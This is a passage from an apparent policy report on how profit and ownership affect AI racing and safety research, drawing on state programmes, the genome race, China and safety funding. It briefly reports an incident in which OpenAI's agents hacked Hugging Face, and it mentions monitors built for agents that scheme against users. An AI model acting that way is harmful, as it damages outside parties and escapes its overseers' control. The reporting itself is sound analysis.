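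Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's argument is less favourable to public ownership when applied to safety research, because it implies that state employees have less reason than private contractors to look for improvements. But a contractor has a stronger reason only if somebody will pay for the result. If nobody will, their argument implies that neither has much reason to do the research, which then depends on people who care about the problem and a funder willing to pay them before they have anything to sell.

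## State-funded races and state-directed economies

The reactors and nursing homes in the last section passed from one private owner to another. Governments have also run large technical projects themselves, without shareholders, and several became races.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of a fear that Germany would build them first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger, and Roosevelt gave final approval for a bomb in December 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the project cost about $22 billion in 2008 prices and took 1% of federal spending in its peak year. Based on figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project accounted for about 0.6% of the total US cost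 of the war.

Most of the money went on factories. Hanford and Oak Ridge, the sites that made the plutonium and enriched uranium, took around 80% of it and the Los Alamos laboratory only 4%, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* points out. The chemical company DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It began work on the first large reactor in 1943 and had it running in September 1944. A contractor with practically no profit at stake can evidently work very fast for a customer in a hurry. (DuPont also wanted to shed its reputation for profiteering from the First World War.)

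The Manhattan Project did not visibly slow after it lost the competitor it was meant to beat. By the end of 1944 the threat of a German bomb had largely gone. American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left because he thought the reason for the work had disappeared, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that his staff never pushed harder for speed than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August. The United States was still fighting Japan, so the bomb still had a military purpose.

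Peace slowed the American nuclear programme, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as languishing until the late 1940s. The Soviet Union then tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The government owned the programme throughout, so war and rivalry can explain these changes of pace but ownership can't.

The government also paid for safety research that no customer would have bought. Physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, which would have killed the people who built the bomb, and calculated that it could not. But public ownership did not remove the externality from the waste at Hanford, which mostly threatened other people later on. The project took less care over that waste, and the US government still expects to spend hundreds of billions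 of dollars cleaning it up.

### Soviet deadlines

The Soviet missile programme also had no shareholders, but its managers worked to political deadlines. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history of the Soviet space programme, describes a case from October 1960, when a new intercontinental missile, the R-16, developed faults on its launch pad with its tanks full. The engineers could have drained it and sent it back for repair, but that would have meant a long delay, and Soviet leaders wanted a launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution. The state commission in charge, under Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, decided to repair the missile on the pad while it was still fuelled. The next day an engine fired by accident, and the explosion killed more than 70 people, including Nedelin, whose death the government blamed on a plane crash.

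In April 1967 Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. None of the spacecraft's uncrewed test flights had fully succeeded, but officials went ahead with a crewed one. Three American astronauts had died three months earlier in a fire during a ground test for Apollo, which was also a state programme with a political deadline. These cases were picked because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often state programmes fail, but they do show that people cut corners for reasons other than money.

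### The race for the human genome

Both competitors in the space race were governments. In the 1990s, a public project raced a private company, and both sides' plans are on record.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international, mainly publicly funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter set up a company, Celera, to do it faster.

| Date of announcement | Public project's plan | Celera's plan |
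|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Finish by 2005 | – |
| May 1998 | – | Finish within three years |
| Autumn 1998 | Rough draft by December 2001, finish by 2003 | – |
| March 1999 | Rough draft by spring 2000, finish by 2003 at the latest | Finish by the end of 2001 |

Celera and the publicly funded teams published drafts of the human genome in the same week of February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public teams continued and declared the work complete in April 2003.

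Celera probably doesn't deserve credit for the whole two-year speed-up, but the public project's sudden switch to a rough draft is hard to explain without it. Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* reported that Venter's announcement surprised the project's leaders, who spent the summer rethinking their schedule. They also asked for more money, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. When they moved the draft forward again in 1999, they credited the efficiency of their pilot projects, though some researchers credited the race, as the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* noted at the time. Both could be right. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, adds that two leading sequencers already believed in the mid-1990s that they could finish before 2005 with only gradual improvements.

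Quality suffered for a while. The public project had planned to produce a near-perfect sequence from the start, but now released an incomplete one first. Its leaders kept their final standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters and spent two more years reaching it. The finished version covered about 99% of the part of the genome that holds most of the genes, with 341 gaps (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008, *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence*). The quality of Celera's work is harder to judge. In April 2000 Francis Collins, who led the public project and was Celera's main rival, complained that the company had checked its data three times instead of the promised ten (The Washington Times, 2000). Celera disputed his criticism.

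The biggest difference was in access to data. The public laboratories aimed to post new sequences on the internet within 24 hours. Venter proposed to release data every three months, and told his critics that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Celera later charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year for its database. Celera could also use the public project's data in its own assembly, but the public project got no such help from Celera. A public AI laboratory could face the same imbalance with private companies.

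Public money also paid for work that led to no product. The American project set aside 3% of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics, and raised the share to 5% in 1992.

### What Celera's rights cost

Celera had exclusive rights over a gene only until the public project sequenced it too. Until then, companies had to negotiate a licence to build a product on it. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this arrangement to measure how such rights affect later research.

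Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of the total. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of them, compared with 5.4% of other genes sequenced in the same year. The raw gap exaggerates the damage, because some of the public teams had started with genes that doctors already knew were important. Williams therefore compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and a gene's release year had no detectable link to how much scientists had previously written about it. Publications on each group increased in the year it became free, but knowledge about the second group lagged for years, so even one extra year of exclusive rights had a lasting effect. Across her tests, Williams estimates that Celera's exclusive rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

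Williams doesn't estimate how much sooner everyone had the genome because Celera joined in. By a rough calculation, a 25% loss of research on 6% of genes over nine years is equivalent to losing about seven weeks of research on all genes. If Celera brought the whole genome forward by more than a couple of months, science probably gained on balance. Williams suggests that a one-off payment to Celera for its rights might have been better still.

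The public genome project sped up when a private rival appeared. Its leaders had no profits to protect, but they wanted to keep the genome free for everyone. The extra speed was welcome in medicine, but it is what supporters of a slowdown want to avoid in AI. Models of public entry cover the reverse case, in which a government joins a race between companies, so the genome race is better evidence of how a public laboratory would behave than of how companies would respond to one.

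### Why planned economies invented so little for consumers

A single state project can draw on people and machinery from an economy that runs on profit. The Soviet Union and its allies provide a much fuller test of whether weaker profit incentives slow development, because they removed private profit from nearly all of industry.

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who lived and worked under central planning, argues in *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010) that capitalism produced every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and that the socialist system could at most develop new military ones. Under capitalism, an inventor whom one company turns away can try another company or an investor. Success can make people extremely rich, firms that don't innovate lose customers, and investors have spare money to put into many ideas that will fail. An inventor in a planned economy needed permission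 from superiors, who gained little if the idea worked and took the blame if it didn't. Planners had committed the investment budget in advance. Because goods were scarce, a factory could sell what it already made without improving it.

Kornai's example is Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who built a working prototype of a small floppy disk in the 1970s. The officials above him didn't back large-scale production.

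Factory managers had a more everyday reason to avoid new products, as Joseph Berliner explained in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). Suppose a manager earns a bonus for making 1,000 machines a year. Retooling for a better model is risky and would cut this year's output to 900, which would cost the manager the bonus. The factory could make 1,200 next year, but once planners saw that, they would raise the target and make the manager's job harder.

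By 1989 this view was not controversial. *Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, a paper from that year, describes a large Western literature that had reached much the same conclusion, and adds that Soviet and East European scholars had started to agree. Planned economies were poorer to begin with, and Western governments restricted what technology they could buy, so comparing them with Western economies somewhat overstates the effect of planning. East and West Germany are a closer comparison, though not a perfect one. In 1974 Volkswagen launched the Golf to succeed the Beetle, while East Germany went on making the Trabant with a two-stroke engine until 1990.

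The military exception counts against the idea that taking profit out of AI would slow it. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, using rockets that came out of its missile programme. Its leaders gave such projects first claim on scarce people and materials, and the engineers, unlike the rest of Soviet industry, faced a serious competitor. Given AI's strategic importance, a nationalised AI industry would more likely be treated like the missile programme than like a consumer industry such as car making.

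Priority didn't always work, though. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's designs, despite the military importance of computing. A missile programme could take the best parts from other industries, but a computer industry needed many good suppliers. AI depends on advanced chips, which also require many good suppliers. A state that had abolished profit throughout its economy might struggle to make such chips, while one that nationalised only its AI laboratories could keep buying them from private companies.

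### Whether state owners were safer

Soviet nuclear power is evidence that public owners are not naturally careful. In 1983, tests on new Chernobyl-type reactors found that lowering the control rods to shut down the reactor could briefly raise its power. The designers told the plants about the problem but did not fix it before the explosion of April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group described these events in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) and criticised the Soviet regulator as weak. The same state designed, built, ran and inspected the reactors, whereas the privately owned American plants that Hausman studied faced an agency that could shut them down.

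In Chinese coal mining, state ownership at first looks safer. Official figures for the mid-2000s show about one death per million tonnes of coal in large state mines and more than five in small township and village mines, many of them privately owned. But the large mines also had better machinery and more training, so ownership explains an unknown part of the gap. American coal mines, nearly all private, had about 0.03 deaths per million tonnes. That comparison is also skewed, in favor of private mines, because much American coal comes from surface mines, which are safer.

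Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015) looks more directly at the relationship between a company and the state that inspects it. They compared Chinese companies whose senior executives had held high government office with companies without such connections. Workers at the connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at the others. The pattern also held when they followed the same company over time, which makes it less likely that connected companies just did more dangerous work. The difference in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

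Safety targets can also encourage misreporting. In a later study, Fisman and Wang looked at a Chinese programme that set a ceiling on accidental deaths in each province, with consequences for officials' careers. Reported deaths clustered just under the ceiling, which suggests that some officials adjusted the figures. A government that owned an AI laboratory and also judged its safety would have similar reasons to be lenient, and the laboratory's managers would have similar reasons to produce good numbers.

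### AI development in China

China's AI developers are mostly private companies, although the country is sometimes cited as an example of AI without the profit motive. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. The state set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in 2025, and in August of that year it published a plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% take-up by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets reward spreading AI through the economy, not specifically being first to build the most powerful system, although companies and officials may want that as well.

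The law covers both development and safety. A new article in China's Cybersecurity Law commits the government to supporting AI research, data and computing power, and to better monitoring of risks. It places no new binding duties on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

Despite state direction, China has several AI developers rather than one national project. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the threat from Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems for anyone to download. In Gan's model, publishing removes much of the reason to race, but only if every developer publishes.

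The evidence on safety work in China is not encouraging. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that people it met around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 gave the impression that the leading laboratories treat safety mostly as compliance with rules and seldom as a research priority. It also reports that regulators concentrate on keeping politically sensitive content out of AI output. A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy everywhere. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control over AI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the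 danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

State-backed institutions in China also work on AI safety. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a detailed framework for managing the risks of frontier systems and published test results alongside the framework. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs an official group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he used the group's first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The standards body's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents.

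Not all of this results from China's economic system. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), and American export controls are part of the reason. Several people the Asia Society spoke to said that China's shortage leaves laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They have a motive to say this because they want the controls lifted, but a shortage could limit safety work whoever owns the laboratory.

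Chinese developers also started behind. A follower can learn from methods the leaders have published, which makes its progress look fast relative to what it spends. It can also put off research into dangers that the leaders will encounter first. Chinese rules on content also give companies a reason to spend their safety budgets on compliance, a problem that American companies hardly have.

The United States isn't a pure example of profit-driven development either. This September, AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* named both profit and competition with China among the obstacles to a slowdown. Both countries have profit-seeking companies in a race that their governments also want to win, so a difference between the two can't be explained by only one of them having a profit motive.

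A comparison within China would hold more of this constant, because Shanghai AI Lab and DeepSeek face the same export controls and censors. Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, has published a risk framework and test results, while DeepSeek stayed out of the second round of commitments. That fits the claim that public money reaches safety research. But this compares only one laboratory with one company, and Shanghai AI Lab doesn't depend on having the best model on the market, so its record can't show how it would behave if the government told it to win a capability race.

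## What companies, governments and donors spend on AI safety research

Donors are on course to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times the roughly $570 million they gave in 2025. Those totals are sums of estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a website where people fund projects, is one of the 13. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

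The table adds the main programmes through which companies and governments pay outside researchers. All the figures are from Manifund.

| Payer | Amount | What the money is for | How firm the latest figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Donors* | | | |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M (2025), $1,000M (2026) | AI safety and some other catastrophic risks | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing (2025), $250M (2026) | Safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity, effects on young people | Manifund's estimate |
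| Longview Philanthropy | $60M (2025), $200M (2026) | AI safety, mostly through advice to wealthy donors | A target that Longview has since taken off its website |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (2025), $64M (2026) | Mostly extreme risks from AI | Close to final |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (2025), $20M (2026) | Academic research | Manifund's estimate |
| Eight other donors | $52M (2025), $318M (2026) | Varies, and includes some animal welfare | Forecasts and targets |
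| *Companies* | | | |
| Nvidia | $250M over five years from 2026 | UK research on the safety and security of AI agents | A promise of computing, not cash |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | Over $10M since 2023 | Outside safety research | Mostly paid out |
| Mercor | $5M (2026) | Outside safety research | A promise |
| *Governments* | | | |
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27M in total | Making AI systems pursue the aims people intend | A pool that includes company and donor money |
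| US AI Forge | About $1.5M per award | University work on understanding and controlling AI | Still choosing projects in November |

Much of this money doesn't pay for research. Coefficient Giving, for example, is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. Other grants pay for courses, events and policy work. The donor rows overlap a little because some funders give through other funders. Moskovitz, for instance, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026.

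The two government rows exclude the running costs of the official institutes. Britain started the forerunner of its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. In 2025, the institute had about 75 staff, the European AI Office 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ten, according to a rough count of the field.

### Money promised and money paid

Coefficient Giving is fairly open about its grants, but its figures for 2026 range from $287 million to over $1 billion. The higher figure comes from its September post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and covers technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). By the same definition, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

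The low figure is Manifund's total for 2026, taken this autumn from Coefficient's public grants database. The database is updated late and is incomplete. For instance, it omits $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation, which is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made. Elsewhere, Coefficient says it expects its grants for AI and biosecurity to total around $1 billion. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million by September, which would leave roughly $850 million for AI.

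Coefficient's spending on all causes, including global health and farm animals, is larger still. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

By late September, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as the safety of AI models. It still hadn't published a list of those grants by November. If the foundation pays out the AI money at the same rate as the rest, it will have paid only about $60 million of the $250 million in the table by the time it has announced the whole sum.

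Donors do not always spend what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign of the money, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

### What companies spend

AI companies give very little of their revenue to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, opened its safety fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Anthropic now takes in that much revenue about every 80 minutes. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists one batch of 11 projects that shared just over $5 million. The fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

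Others offer computing credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's platform. These credits cost the company less than cash would and may also attract users.

Companies presumably spend far more on their own safety staff. The 2025 count that covered the official institutes also listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but those figures are an outsider's guesses and look low. Better access to the companies' accounts would help in estimating this spending, but someone would still have to decide which work to count as safety research, because it overlaps with product development.

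Promises of computing power are also hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team broke up within a year, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

The total for safety spending depends heavily on what is labelled as safety research. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has raised $8 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), and describes its only product as "a safe superintelligence". Counting all of that as safety money would add more than four times what all the donors in the table together expect to give in 2026. But the company also intends to build an AI system more capable than any human, which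 is large-scale capability research, and its investors expect a return. Without a breakdown of its budget, it is safer to leave the $8 billion out.

Accounts cannot show what these companies would have spent on safety under different owners. If one company spends twice as much as another, the reason could be its legal form, its founders' beliefs, or the demands of customers such as banks and hospitals.

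### Safety money and data centres

Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, according to a tally Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

People like to divide a figure of this kind by a figure for safety. The answer depends heavily on what goes into each.

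| | Investment | Safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $725 billion | $350 million | About 2,070 to 1 |
| Middle | $725 billion | $1.85 billion | About 390 to 1 |
| Low | $181 billion | $4 billion | About 45 to 1 |

The top row counts only the 2026 grants that Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made public by the autumn, and the middle row counts everything the 13 donors expect to give. The bottom row is partly guesswork. It counts a quarter of the new capacity as going to capability research, and adds $2 billion for the companies' own safety work (a thousand people at $1 million each, and the same amount for computing) and $150 million for governments. Doubling the guess for companies would make the ratio 30 to 1.

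The often-quoted ratio of 10,000 to 1 doesn't fit 2026, though it may fit some earlier year or a narrower definition. Applied to $725 billion, it would put worldwide safety spending at only $72.5 million a year, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August.

Even the low ratio is a poor measure of how neglected safety research is. The companies will use most of the chips in those data centres to answer customers' questions, rank advertisements or run other firms' software. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. The buildings and chips will last for years, while most of a year's grants go on salaries.

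Safety research also needs less equipment. The non-profit FAR.AI secured just over $30 million in commitments in 2025, as it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, open a technical governance division, train at least 20 fellows a year and run more workshops. The same amount would buy about a thousand advanced AI chips at $30,000 each, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses.

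The gap is very wide on any of these definitions. But a field that spends a 45th of what another spends could be underfunded or well funded, depending on how much useful work is left undone for lack of money. Charles Jones's estimate that society should spend at least 1% of output on reducing the risk from AI is a better standard, and current spending is far below it.

### Who studies what

Companies have an outsized influence on published safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on generative AI by companies and universities from 2020 to March 2025. Companies published fewer papers, but their 1,527 papers had nearly 120,000 citations, about 78 each. Companies were even more dominant by total citations in research on safety and reliability. Their lead there came mainly from work on aligning and testing models, and most of the testing took place before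 release.

These topics are closely related to the companies' products, as expected from the argument about appropriability. But citations are only a rough guide to effort, because a company can do a lot of safety work without publishing any of it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

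The field as a whole has moved towards work on existing chatbots. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts safety papers by subject.

| Subject | Share of safety papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Attacking, defending and restricting models | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a system with goals would reason and act, is about as far from a product as safety research gets. The field may not have shrunk at all while other safety research grew, although the collapse in its share of papers looks like the neglect that Nelson and Arrow predicted for basic research. The 2020 percentages are exactly what 19 papers and six papers out of 34 would give, and *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. If there were a thousand safety papers in 2025,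 a 0.6% share would again be six papers.

Donors do fund some of this theory, in small amounts. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

Donors differ from companies more clearly in the policy work they fund than in the technical research. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which developers have little reason to fund. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, including by checking that others keep to agreements.

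Donors also pay for scrutiny of the companies. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit, to help analyse the attack. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but there was no obvious customer for Redwood's early work.

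Companies and donors often fund the same organizations and subjects in technical research. FAR.AI's supporters include both Coefficient and the companies' own fund. That fund also paid Apollo Research to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, a subject donors care about too. Some donors fund faster AI development as well as safety. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, spends more of its AI budget on useful applications and faster progress than on safety.

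The evidence partly supports the claim that non-profit money funds work that companies neglect. It would be stronger if someone had sorted published research by who paid for it as well as by where the authors worked, because a company can sponsor a university paper and the studies of publications don't count such papers separately.

### Donors who own part of the race

When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the others. The Center, now called Macroscopic, expects to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation and the donors with these connections to Anthropic account for about 77% of the expected 2026 total.

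That doesn't mean 77% of the money comes from AI shares. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*), and the 2021 investors may since have sold or given away their stakes. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, and Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI.

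Future donations will depend even more on the value of AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would have about $370 billion to give away, or $37 billion a year if they gave 10% annually. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' stock-market listings to create the world's largest charities. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of these donations, estimates that $6.84 billion a year would go to AI safety in a strict sense, nearly four times the 2026 total, which uses a broader definition. The model's main result depends on only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and the same crash would reduce the value of both.

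The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One mentioned that Anthropic's Claude had estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher. Another thought safety funding would matter much less if that happened, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

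Some of the profit from the AI race currently pays for safety research, so weakening the profit incentive could also reduce funding for that research. If half of donors' money came from AI shares and a new tax cut the value of those shares by 20%, donations would eventually fall by 10%, or $185 million a year at the 2026 level. Safety research would lose that money unless the government replaced it.

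Owning AI shares may also affect what donors want to fund. A person whose wealth depends on Anthropic could pay for better safety tests but be slower to support a law that would halve the company's sales. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient now gives the shares from its investments in AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that its policy grants stay independent.

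Critics from the opposite camp also object to how few donors provide the money. Fortune (2025) reported research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt that traces more than $1 billion of spending on extreme AI risks to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. A Manifund database lists over 800 funders, but most are small. Coefficient itself argued for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), partly because they would explore more kinds of research.

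### Money, people or computers

Large donors say they are short of people more than money. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by its staff's time, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the organisation, says new hires would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient has about 75 full-time AI safety staff, including support staff, who each handle roughly $13 million a year on average.

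Money is still scarce for newcomers who want $30,000, even though established groups can raise tens of millions. A $1 million programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications this year. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33. The shortage of grantmakers may explain this difference, since judging a small application can take nearly as long as judging a large one.

Computing is a growing cost for safety researchers, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for it. More money isn't enough for researchers outside the AI companies, because they also need access to the companies' models.

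The supply of trained researchers is probably the tightest limit on safety research. By a rough count, about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 worked on policy and related subjects. The count misses many academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, while donors' spending is set to more than triple in 2026. Some of the extra money will be held for later years, because many of the new grants cover several years. Some will go to higher pay, as Goolsbee found in a study of American research budgets.

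Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to offer higher salaries, and it hopes that people at the leading AI companies will leave to start their own safety projects. If the companies don't replace the people who leave, donors' money will have crowded out company money, although the researchers may be freer to publish their results.

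## How AI developers with different legal forms have behaved

The leading American AI developers include two public benefit corporations, one of them controlled by a non-profit, and several conventional companies. If legal form restrains the capability race, developers with a duty to the public should give up more speed or revenue for safety than the others. Only decisions that slow a developer down or reduce its revenue can test this, since any company would do safety work that pleases its customers.

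### OpenAI, a non-profit that needed billions

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk and others. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never announced that a project met this condition.

Donors eventually gave the non-profit OpenAI about $130 million, far too little for the computing power its researchers wanted. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could still receive $1 billion, so investors still had plenty of reason to want OpenAI to beat its competitors.

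Non-profit control did not make OpenAI slow to release products. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board never said that the dispute was about safety, so the episode is better evidence of how much power such a board has than of how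 cautious it is. Even with the legal right to remove a chief executive, a board may be unable to make the decision last if the staff can take the business elsewhere.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. It dropped the plan to end that control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring in October. The company became a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety matters the directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' returns.

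No other leading AI developer has a stronger formal check on product releases than OpenAI, whose foundation has a committee that can delay them. But most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it stands to lose money if the committee delays an important product.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety before its restructuring, when the non-profit had full formal control. It promised its team working on the safety of superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be delivered over four years. As the company bought more chips, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its total. Yet Fortune's sources said that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI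 didn't publish how much computing power the team received, so outsiders couldn't check whether it was keeping the promise.

In August 2026, OpenAI devoted computing power to monitoring its models during training and testing. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power those activities used. Monitoring protects OpenAI's own systems immediately, unlike safety research on a future superhuman AI.

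### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They made their company a public benefit corporation, but that legal form is a weak safeguard by itself. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, so people harmed by an accident could not sue on those grounds.

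Control of the votes matters more than legal form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders control most other matters with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that this could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The arrangement protects the founders from investor pressure to move either faster or more slowly.

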